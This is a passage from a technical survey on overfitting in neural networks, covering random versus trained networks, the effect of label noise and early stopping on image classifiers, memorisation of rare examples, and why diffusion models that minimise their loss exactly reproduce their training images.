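for other kinds of noise. With ε = 0.1, these are 0.18 and 0.28, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.10. The overfitting is therefore tempered, and for independent noise the error is the same as that of the nearest-neighbour rule.

The counting argument explains both formulas. To fit the noisy labels, a network can combine the correct small network with a second one that records which labels are wrong and flips the output for those examples. Harel and colleagues prove that the second network needs only slightly more than nH(ε) one-bit weights, which is close to the minimum for recording an arbitrary set of εn errors. The effective list therefore contains roughly 2^(nH(ε)) functions. A function with test error r fits n noisy examples with probability (1 − r)ⁿ,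 so we can expect the list to contain one only if 1 − r is at least 2^(−H(ε)), which gives the second formula.

For independent noise we can be more precise. Suppose a function disagrees with the correct rule on a fraction q of new inputs. To fit the training set, it has to disagree on the εn examples with wrong labels and agree on the rest, which happens with probability

q^(εn) (1 − q)^((1−ε)n).

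This probability is largest at q = ε, where it equals 2^(−nH(ε)). For any other q it is exponentially smaller, and a list of 2^(nH(ε)) functions is too short to contain a match. The random network is therefore wrong on new inputs about as often as the training labels are wrong. The good interpolators of earlier sections, which differ from the correct rule only in tiny regions around mislabelled training points, occupy too little volume to turn up in a random draw.

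Harel and colleagues prove the same limits for the network that fits the data with the fewest weights, so an explicit preference for small networks does no better. For random networks, the theorem allows far more than n weights but requires far fewer than n neurons. It also requires at least 16 layers and more than n^(3/4) extra neurons in several of them, which is about 32,000 per layer for a million examples even before logarithmic factors. Harel and colleagues concede that this may be impractical for real data sets. The theorem does allow input dimensions between the very low and very high values that earlier theorems on overfitting in neural networks required.

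### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, the exact copies of a small network have no volume, because each copied weight must equal one exact value. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, therefore count approximate copies in ReLU networks, where each copied weight may vary within a short interval around its original value. The extra neurons have negative biases and only very small weights from the copied neurons, so their inputs stay below zero and they output zero. All the weights leading out of them are therefore free. The volume of these approximate copies depends on how sensitive the small network is to small changes in its weights.

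Suppose the large network has width W and depth D, and a small one of width w and depth d computes the correct function to within half of a tolerance τ. Madhow and Wang measure the share of new inputs on which a random fitting network misses the correct value by more than τ. Ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs, this share is at most

wdWD/n with clean labels, and

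W(wD + m)d/n with m corrupted labels.

An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt after seeing the inputs, provided that the changes are bounded.

The clean rate is informative only when n is well above wdWD. Take w = 5, d = 2, W = 10,000 and D = 4, with ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and τ = 0.01. This network has 300 million weights, and with the logarithms included, the bound becomes useful somewhere above 10 million examples, depending on the omitted constant. At W = 100, the network has only about 31,000 weights but the bound requires more than 100,000 examples, so it is not useful when there are more weights than examples.

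The second rate still tends to zero if m grows more slowly than n. If a constant fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about Wε, treating d as a constant. For a network of width 1,000, this is below 1 only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. But in the binary networks of Harel and colleagues, the error measured against the correct labels was about ε at any permitted width. The factor W probably comes from the proof method, not from a real increase in error with width. Madhow and Wang also point out that their result for constant noise holds at a particular sample size. For much larger samples, a logarithmic factor makes the bound grow without limit.

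### Experiments with a few dozen images

Peleg and Hein tested the volume hypothesis by drawing random networks and comparing them with networks trained by SGD. For one comparison they used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network. Each method produced 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly. The average test accuracies were:

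| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

The first two rows reproduce the agreement that Chiang and colleagues had reported. Peleg and Hein attribute it to the unusually large starting weights. These make the network's outputs large, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are tiny as soon as the network classifies every image correctly, and training practically stops. Smaller weights don't help guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

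Much of SGD's advantage seems to arise after the network has fitted the data. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the results were as good as those from ordinary starting weights. SGD keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss after the classification error reaches zero, which tends to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Guess-and-check stops at zero errors, so the two methods sample different sets of solutions.

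Widening the network improved the results of SGD but hardly changed those of guess-and-check, or the probability that a random network fitted the data. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Greater depth made random networks that fit the data generalise worse and did not help SGD, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture. They stress that this applies to tiny training sets and that deeper networks can do better with more data.

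### Larger training sets

Other experiments support the volume hypothesis. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as those trained by SGD. In a test with 250 MNIST images and a 362-parameter network, accuracy was about 76% for typical networks and 68% for SGD. The advantage faded in wide networks.

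Pakman and colleagues suspected that the number of training examples explained the conflict, so they tested training sets of intermediate size. Their networks had about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, each equal to +1 or −1, and sorted images into ten classes. Guess-and-check was infeasible, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy.

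The algorithm changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate g of the number of networks with each combination. It accepts a change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), which steers the search towards rare combinations. After each step it multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor above 1. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it reduces the factor and continues until g stabilises. The longest runs took almost four weeks.

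Each cell of the next table gives three test accuracies, in percent: the most common accuracy among random networks that fit all the training images, the average after gradient descent on the full training set, and the average after SGD. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
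| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

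Random networks become much more accurate with more data, and their test accuracies cluster more tightly around the most common value. Gradient descent's lead over them falls from 21–30 percentage points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

The table supports this only in part. Between 300 and 600 images, the lead of gradient descent or SGD grows in four of the twelve comparisons, although trained networks' accuracies vary by several points between runs. The lead in percentage points also has to shrink as both methods approach 100%. From 30 to 600 images, the ratio of errors made by the base network drawn at random to errors made by the one trained with gradient descent rises from 1.7 to 2.2 on MNIST and falls from 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST.

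Sample size alone can't explain the results of Yang and colleagues either. Their typical networks beat SGD by 8 points with 250 MNIST images, but Pakman and colleagues' typical networks trailed SGD by 6 to 15 points with 300. Network size may matter more, since Yang and colleagues' network had 362 parameters, barely more than the number of images, and the advantage over SGD shrank as their networks got wider.

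Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary weights and small networks differ from ordinary practice. They had to train their networks with a special version of gradient descent, so that method could account for part of the remaining lead. They also found that wider random networks predicted better, whereas Peleg and Hein found almost no effect of width. Nobody has yet made such a comparison on a full image data set, where random networks should compare best with trained ones according to both the theory and the trend in the table.

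## Image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels

In theory, a random network that fits noisy labels is wrong on new inputs about as often as its training labels are wrong. Trained image classifiers have had a similar error rate in experiments. Stopping training before the network has fitted the wrong labels helped in some experiments but not in others.

### How test error rises with label noise

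Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra channels in each layer, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR10. They flipped a fraction p of the training labels, with p between 0 and 0.5, trained the network until it fitted every label, and measured its error on correctly labelled test images. They repeated this for training sets of several sizes.

As the training set grew, the test error levelled off at a value that increased with p. If the overfitting were benign, it would have approached zero for every p below 0.5. In all the classification experiments, the limiting error looked linear in p with a slope of one, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about one point. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same slope, since its error measured against the correct classes is p. Nobody has yet explained why trained networks share it.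 In regression, label noise usually raises the error less, as in the kernel estimates for very wide ReLU networks.

Mallinar and colleagues found poor generalisation even on a trivial task, in which every point had the same correct class. They drew points on a sphere in ten dimensions and flipped some of the labels. With up to 360,000 training examples, a fully connected network that fitted the flipped labels still didn't learn to predict the correct class everywhere.

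Early stopping lowered the test error of networks trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers. Mallinar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the stopping time for each noise level and training-set size. As the data grew, the test error of the stopped networks approached zero, even at sizeable noise levels, while the error of networks trained to the end still approached a line that rose with the noise level. They found the same difference between one pass through the data and training to interpolation for a fully connected network on handwritten digits. These data sets are of moderate size at most, and they leave open whether trained networks can overfit benignly on some realistic tasks.

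### Why shared patterns come first

Stopping training early can help because a network fits some labels sooner than others. Arpit and colleagues observed in 2017 that deep networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones.

Suppose 1,000 images share a visual pattern and 100 of them have the wrong label. Early in training, all the images contribute about equally to the gradient, so 900 contributions link the pattern to the right class and 100 weaken that link. To fit a wrongly labelled image, the network has to use details found only in that image, and only that image's gradient pushes the network to use them. Once the network has learned the pattern, the correctly labelled images contribute little, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the wrongly labelled ones.

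Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured this change of phase. They computed the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the last layer and asked how many directions these gradients spread over. Their measure is the effective rank,

exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the gradients' total variance in the k-th principal direction. It equals the number of directions if all shares are equal. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the effective rank rose while the networks memorised wrong labels and fell again afterwards. Its peak was about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% wrong ones.

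They also recorded how much the rank dropped when they removed each example. At the peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 most influential examples had wrong labels. The figure was 94% on a version of CIFAR10 with real annotators' mistakes, so the effect does not depend on artificial noise. In several runs the rank began to rise before the test accuracy fell, although they identified that moment only in retrospect.

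### Late overfitting in a two-layer network

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated when each phase happens in a simple case. The network has m hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is the activation function and each wᵢ has length 1. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, and the labels depend on a single hidden direction u of the input, plus noise with standard deviation τ. The number of examples n grows in proportion to md, roughly the number of weights. If the output weights aᵢ start at a constant size, training by gradient descent with very small steps has three phases:

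| Training time | Training error | Test error | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Falls | Falls equally | Stay bounded |
| Much longer, but well below m | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Grow, but stay well below √m |
| Of order m or more | Falls to zero | Rises | Reach order √m |

In the first phase, the hidden units turn towards u, and in favourable cases the test error falls to the Bayes risk. In the last phase, the component of each wᵢ along u shrinks to order 1/√m, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

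The size of the output weights determines when overfitting starts, because a network with small output weights cannot fit noise. By a classical bound, the average correlation between the network's outputs and noise is at most a constant times ā√(d/n), where ā is the average size of the output weights. To fit noise of standard deviation τ, ā must therefore be at least of order τ√(n/d), which is proportional to √m. A network that is 100 times wider and has 100 times more data needs output weights ten times as large, and because the weights grow slowly, it starts overfitting about 100 times later.

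Montanari and Urbani conclude that training to interpolation is generally suboptimal and that it is best to stop at the end of the first phase. Starting with output weights of order √m is even worse, because the network then fits the noise without properly learning u.

Most of this analysis relies on a method from statistical physics that replaces the fitting errors with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. Simulations of real two-layer networks agree closely with its predictions. The rigorous proof shows only that the generalisation gap stays small until a time of order m^(1/4), rather than m.

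### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

Deeper networks can behave differently. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built a training set of 7,000 CIFAR10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with their true labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss. Nothing in an automobile image predicts its label, so the network can fit the label only by memorising it. During training, they tracked the test error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the memorisation error, which is the share of training automobiles for which the network's prediction differed from the random label.

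They compared six architectures, each with about 1, 10 or 100 trained weights per image. The simplest had fixed random filters and trained only its output layer. The other five were three convolutional networks, with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks, ResNet-16 and WRN-28. They trained these five with squared loss and a constant learning rate for 1,500 passes through the data, without augmentation or weight decay, and averaged about 30 runs for each curve.

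With fixed filters, and in the small or shallow networks, the test error first fell and then rose as the network fitted the automobiles' random labels. The larger and deeper networks showed almost no such rise. Their test error was lowest after they had fitted every automobile's random label, so stopping earlier would not have visibly reduced it.

Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could memorise the automobiles' labels in a separate region of its feature space without changing its predictions for animals. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs. About half of these labels are correct by chance, so 10% of all labels are wrong. With squared loss, the deeper networks with 10 or 100 weights per image again did best after fitting all the random labels. Some then got visibly worse, though less so than the shallow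 ones. With cross-entropy loss, augmentation and a decaying learning rate, all the deep networks stayed close to their lowest error.

In the automobile version, the result also held when they varied the number of images from 1,536 to 9,216 and the share of random labels from 0 to 0.8, and when they tried several optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. Networks settled at quite different test errors across these settings, but the test error hardly rose late in training.

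These networks had reached zero classification error on the random labels, but not zero loss. Under squared loss, zero loss requires every output to equal exactly +1 or −1, and the training loss was still falling slowly after 1,500 passes. The experiments therefore don't rule out a later rise in test error.

### A kernel that should be trained to the end

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a kernel method to find out whether the best predictor can be the one that fits all the noise. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. With probability 1 − ε, the label is the sign of w⋆·x for a fixed vector w⋆, and with probability ε it is decided by a coin toss. The kernel is a smooth function g(x·x′/d), and training lowers the squared loss in very small steps until the predictor fits every training label exactly.

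When n and d are large and in proportion, the matrix of similarities between the training inputs is approximately

**K** ≈ A·XXᵀ/d + B·I, with A = g′(0) and B = g(1) − g(0) − g′(0),

apart from a constant that does not affect the errors. The term with A is ordinary linear regression and learns the shared rule. The term with B compares each example only with itself. It lets the function match a label exactly without changing predictions elsewhere, like the narrow spikes that Haas and colleagues added to a smooth kernel. On new inputs, the fully trained predictor acts like linear ridge regression with the penalty b = B/A, and this ratio decides whether stopping helps.

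The best ridge penalty is the ratio of noise to signal. The correlation between a label and w⋆·x is a = (1 − ε)√(2/π), so a linear function explains a share a² of the labels' variance. The best value of b is therefore

b⋆ = (1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is 1.45 for ε = 0.2. For that noise level and two examples per dimension, their formulas give these test errors, measured against the true rule:

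| Ratio b | Test error during training | Test error at interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (below b⋆) | Falls, then rises | 26.8% |
| 1.45 (equal to b⋆) | Falls to the end | 24.8% |
| 10 (above b⋆) | Falls to the end | 25.7% |

Training first learns the directions in which the inputs vary most, and it learns the weak directions, in which they vary least, last. If b is below b⋆, the built-in penalty is too small and the weak directions add too much noise for the signal they carry, so the last part of training makes the predictions worse. If b is at or above b⋆, the penalty shrinks the weak directions enough for training to improve the predictions until the end. The boundary b⋆ doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the starting weights.

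At b = b⋆, the interpolating predictor has a lower test error than any other kernel of this type stopped at any time. Early stopping cannot quite match it, because after a time t it multiplies the strength of a direction with variance s by

s(1 − e^(−t(s+b)))/(s + b),

with t in suitable units. This is never proportional to the ideal s/(s + b⋆) in all directions at once. The differences are small, however. For one kernel with b ≈ 1.9, stopping helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random, and the gains they chart are a few tenths of a percentage point.

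An explicit ridge penalty that makes up the difference between b and b⋆ gives exactly the same test error without interpolating, so fitting the noise does not itself lower the test error, as with the spiky kernel.

### How the findings fit together

In their noise curves, Mallinar and colleagues compare fully trained networks across noise levels and training-set sizes, whereas the automobile experiment compares different points in a single run. Wrong labels can raise the test error at every point in a run, yet the error can still be lowest at the end. In the kernel model with two examples per dimension and b = b⋆, the error at interpolation rises from 18.6% without random labels to 24.8% with 20% and 33.4% with 50%. Stopping early doesn't help at any of these noise levels.

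The kernel model does not fully explain the noise curves. With b = b⋆ and 20% random labels, its error falls to about 4% at 100 examples per dimension and tends to zero as the number of examples grows, whereas the trained networks' error levelled off.

The house-number result is harder to reconcile, since early stopping clearly helped a deep residual network there. Mallinar and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels within the classes they tested on, while the animal version of the other experiment had about 10% wrong labels. The two experiments also used different images and learning-rate schedules. Deep networks might therefore still need early stopping when many labels within the tested classes are wrong. Double descent complicates this further, because the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again in one training run.

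The theory also does not explain how a deep network would acquire features with a favourable balance between shared patterns and room for noise. Its kernel is fixed, but a network learns its features from the same partly wrong labels.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn good features from partly wrong labels. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared hidden layers by checking whether an image's nearest neighbour in one network was also close to it in another. In networks with many more weights than needed to fit the data, features learned from moderately noisy labels were about as informative as those learned from clean ones. The noise mainly affected the last layer, where even two networks trained on the same noisy labels gave outputs that predicted each other poorly. If wrong labels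 mostly change how the last layer uses the features, a network can memorise those labels and still have good features. But the tests covered only small convolutional and fully connected networks, and features learned from completely random labels were worse than random features.

### Rare examples that look like noise

If training stops before a network fits the wrong labels, the network may also fail to fit rare examples whose labels are correct. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that stopping early can therefore reduce accuracy overall.

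In this argument, each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Their frequencies have a long tail, with a few common subpopulations and very many rare ones, so a training set of n examples contains many subpopulations exactly once. Suppose the learner cannot predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from it. From a single example, it cannot tell whether the subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, and is therefore likely to matter on new data, or is so rare that it will practically never appear again.

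The expected cost of not fitting it is therefore the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. Feldman proves that for every learning algorithm,

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted).

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. If the learner guesses among ten classes for all of these, it loses about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. This is substantial, since the best possible error is about 15%. The loss would be negligible if very few subpopulations had frequencies near 1/n.

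The conclusion extends to only some wrong labels. If a single example's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the learner should fit it, although some of the labels it fits will be wrong. Not fitting the label then raises the expected error by τ₁ multiplied by the margin by which that label is more likely. If an example belongs to a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the correct label from the other examples, so fitting a wrong one is unnecessary and may be harmful. The argument therefore gives no reason to fit randomly flipped labels on ordinary pictures of cats. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the argument assumes a low rate of noise and an algorithm that cannot tell atypical examples from outliers.

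Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model trained on the full training set predicts the example's label correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. The average of this difference over the examples and over random training sets equals the expected generalisation gap in classification error. A large gap therefore implies that the model has memorised many labels.

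Directly measuring how much a network memorises each example would require retraining it many times per example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained many networks on random subsets of the data and compared those trained with an example to those trained without it. The memorised examples in standard image collections were a mixture of outliers, wrongly labelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy significantly. On MNIST, CIFAR100 and ImageNet, they also found many pairs of similar, unusual training and test images. Without the training image, the network was much less likely to classify the matching test image correctly, while its accuracy on other images hardly changed. These results support the claim that memorising rare, valid examples helps, but they do not separate out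 the harm from fitting the wrong labels among the memorised examples.

Feldman also points to training methods with differential privacy, which guarantees that no single example has much influence on the model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. In one published comparison, accuracy on MNIST was 98% with privacy and 99.2% without it, while accuracy on house numbers was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds random noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

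In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that several regularisation methods made networks worse at fitting random labels without lowering their accuracy on true ones, which seems to suggest that limiting memorisation need not reduce accuracy. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks still fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly but had test accuracies of at most 78%, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two of the methods kept training accuracy lower, at about 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

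## Diffusion models that minimise their loss exactly

Many image generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model that minimises its training loss exactly can only return its training images, so real models produce new images only because training does not reach the minimum. A classifier, by contrast, can fit every training label and still predict new labels well.

### Learning to remove noise

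A diffusion model learns from images with added noise. If x is the vector of the d numbers in an image and z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, the noisy image is

u = αx + σz, with α² + σ² = 1.

The image is almost clean when σ is near 0 and almost pure noise when σ is near 1. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and lowers σ in many small steps. Each step requires the score, ∇log p(u), where p is the density of noisy images at that noise level. The score points in the direction in which p rises fastest.

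Nobody knows p, but a network s can learn the score by predicting the noise. At one noise level, the training loss is

L̂(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖s(αxᵢ + σz) + z/σ‖²,

where the expectation is over z. In practice, one network usually handles all noise levels and minimises a weighted sum of these losses.

To find the exact minimiser, fix a noisy image u. Any of the training images could have produced it. If it was xᵢ, the noise was z = (u − αxᵢ)/σ, and the target −z/σ equals (αxᵢ − u)/σ². Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average of these targets, weighted by the probability of each training image given u:

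s*(u) = Σᵢ wᵢ(u)(αxᵢ − u)/σ², with wᵢ(u) proportional to exp(−‖u − αxᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

This function, the empirical score, is the score of the noisy training set, which is a mixture of n Gaussians centred on the points αxᵢ. Applying the same argument to the whole population gives the population score. Gaussian noise can reach every u, so the training loss determines the function everywhere and has only one minimiser, which leaves no choice between better and worse interpolators.

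### Sampling with two training points

Suppose the data are single numbers, the training set consists of −1 and 1, and α = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The best guess of the clean value behind u is then

D(u) = w₁·(−1) + w₂·1 = tanh(u/σ²).

A common deterministic sampler lowers the noise from σ to σ′ by moving u to D(u) + (σ′/σ)(u − D(u)). If we start at u = 0.5 and halve σ three times before setting it to zero, we get:

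| Noise σ | Position u | Guess D(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

Any positive start ends at the training point 1, and any negative start ends at the training point −1. If the two training points came from a standard normal distribution, the correct guess would be u/(1 + σ²). Using that guess with small steps, the same start would end near 0.35, which is not in the training data.

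With images, a single weight dominates even sooner. At σ = 0.1, if one training image's squared distance from u is 1 less than another's, its weight is e⁵⁰ times as large. The sampler then moves towards the nearest training image.

### Why both losses cannot be small

In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) ask whether a score s can fit the training set and still be accurate for the population. They define the training loss as the mean squared distance between s and the empirical score on noisy training images, and the population loss as the mean squared distance between s and the population score on noisy new images. These differ from the usual losses only by amounts that do not depend on s.

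Their first argument uses the relative Fisher information, the mean squared distance between the two scores on noisy training images:

J = E‖∇log p̂(u) − ∇log p(u)‖²,

where p̂ is the density of the noisy training set. For any s, ‖a − b‖² ≤ 2‖a − s‖² + 2‖s − b‖². Taking a and b to be the two scores, the first term on the right gives twice the training loss. Averaged over random training sets, a noisy training image has the same distribution as a noisy new one, so the second term gives twice the population loss. Therefore, on average,

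training loss + population loss ≥ J/2.

J is very large at low noise because the empirical score near a training image has a squared length of about d/σ², while the population score stays moderate if the data have a smooth density. For images of 3,072 numbers and σ = 0.01, d/σ² is about 31 million.

This argument applies only to a score fixed before the training data are drawn, because otherwise the second term is not the population loss. A trained network could, in principle, follow the empirical score near the training images and the population score everywhere else, like the good interpolator built from a histogram and small boxes. At a single low noise level in many dimensions, its training and population losses could both be small, because noisy new images would almost never fall in the regions around the training images.

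The main theorem of Farghly and colleagues covers trained networks by taking all noise levels together. If the population loss is small across all levels, the sampler's output is close to the population, apart from the last trace of noise. If the training loss is small across all levels, the output is close to the training set in the same sense. A sampler has only one output distribution, so the slightly noisy training set and the slightly noisy population must be close to each other. This requires a substantial share of new images to lie within about 8σ√d of some training image, where σ is now the lowest noise level. If the probability that two random images lie within a distance r falls as r^d′, we need

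n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−d′/2)

once σ is small enough. The exponent contains the intrinsic dimension d′, which for data spread over a smooth surface is the dimension of that surface. If 8σ√d = 0.1, data with 10 intrinsic dimensions require at least 100,000 images and data with 40 require 10²⁰. If the noise levels go all the way down to zero, no finite number is enough.

The theorem constrains real models less than these numbers suggest. With equal weight on all noise levels, it applies when both losses are at most 1/32. Each loss is summed over all d numbers in an image, so for CIFAR10 this limit is about 0.00001 per number, and few real models could be that accurate. The bound also requires σ to be below 0.0023 for images of this size. Farghly and colleagues quote 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ as typical times at which to cut off the noise process, which correspond on their time scale to σ of about 0.045 and 0.0045,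 both above this limit. The theorem shows that the conflict exists in principle, but the evidence for it at realistic settings comes from experiments.

### What regression can do and score matching cannot

A regression function can fit a wrong label within an arbitrarily small region. In diffusion training, however, each image sets targets for all of its noisy versions, which cover a region whose size depends on the noise level σ and not on the number of training images n. The sampler has to pass through such regions to produce an image.

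Farghly and colleagues make the comparison exact with linear models. Suppose the images are standard normal vectors and there are more dimensions than images. The population score is then −u. Among linear scores, the training loss has the unique minimiser

s(u) = −(α²Σ̂ + σ²I)⁻¹u, where Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Along a direction perpendicular to all the training images, Σ̂ contributes nothing, so the coefficient is 1/σ². The noisy training images contain only noise along this direction, so the fitted score treats everything there as noise. At σ = 0.1, the coefficient is 100 instead of the correct 1, which gives a squared error of 99² = 9,801, while a coefficient of zero would give an error of 1.

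Minimum-norm regression sets the coefficient to zero in any direction the training data don't span, so it loses only the signal in that direction. An exact minimiser of the score-matching loss can't default to zero there, because the added noise provides a target in every direction.

### Test error and network width

The same calculation explains how the error depends on the size of the model. With p random linear features and p > n, the score can respond to p directions, but the n training images determine at most n of them. The others receive the harmful coefficient. With 100 images in 1,000 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the population loss per dimension is about 980 for 200 features and 8,800 for 1,000 features. Beyond 1,000 features the loss stays constant, because wider models have the same minimiser, so there is no second descent as there is in regression. The loss is also high for small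 p, where the model is too limited, so the curve has the classical U shape.

Farghly and colleagues tested this on the first 1,000 images of CIFAR10 with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. They varied the base number of channels from 2 to 128, which increased the number of weights by a factor of roughly 4,000, and trained each network for a million steps. The smallest networks produced poor images, intermediate ones produced better new images, and the largest reproduced the training set. Error on 10,000 held-out images fell and then rose as the width increased. The experiment covered only seven widths and one small data set, so it cannot rule out a second fall in test error at much larger widths. However, the theory gives no reason to expect one, since a larger network can only come closer to the same minimiser.

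Two features of ordinary training limit the damage in the linear model. The first is that one network handles many noise levels. If the network ignores the noise level entirely, the harmful coefficient is 1 divided by the average noise variance, so the coefficient stays bounded however low the lowest level is. In a U-Net trained without access to the noise level, widening the range of levels raised the training error at a fixed level, while the test error at that level first fell and then rose.

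The second is early stopping. After training for a time τ, the coefficient in an undetermined direction is

(1 − e^(−2τσ⁴))/σ².

For σ = 0.1, it reaches the correct value of 1 at τ ≈ 50, but rises to 63 at τ = 5,000 and tends to 100. The U-Nets behaved similarly. With early stopping, their test error did not grow with width.

### Good images first, copies later

The time available for early stopping depends on the size of the training set. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A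 lower score is better.

With a network of 4 million weights, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps for every size of training set. The network began to produce copies of training images after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images. It therefore produced good new images for about 200,000 steps with 1,000 training images, and for nearly 3 million steps with 10,000. By the same rule, copying would begin before the images were good if the training set had fewer than about 330 images.

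How often the images are repeated does not explain the delay. Larger training sets still delayed copying in proportion to n when every step used the whole set, so that all networks had seen each of their images equally often. Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to learn and the time before it began copying. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent the empirical score, and copying should not occur however long training lasts.

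Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, derive the dependence on n from kernel regression. The loss is an average over n images, so the part of the score that belongs to one image contributes only 1/n of it. Fitting such a part takes a time of at least order

n/σ^ν,

where ν depends on the kernel and is 1 for very wide ReLU networks. The part of the score that all images share has a strength that does not depend on n, so the time to learn it doesn't either. Wrong labels in image classifiers take longer to fit than shared patterns for a similar reason.

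They also trained networks with about 500 million weights on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR10 images, for 262,144 steps. Again, the time at which copying began grew roughly in proportion to n. At the end of training, between 1% and 100% of the generated images were copies, and the share was lowest for the largest training set. For that set, the FID was lowest at about the time copying began, and stopping there gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies. However, the number of steps per image before copying begins differs between experiments. With 16,384 images, copying began within 16 steps per image, compared with about 300 in the smaller networks of Bonnaire and colleagues.

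Favero and colleagues also tested whether the images generated before this point reflect the population. They trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from both with the same random noise. The networks produced nearly identical images until copying began, after which each network's images moved towards its own training set. The score learned early in training therefore hardly depends on which images are in the training set.

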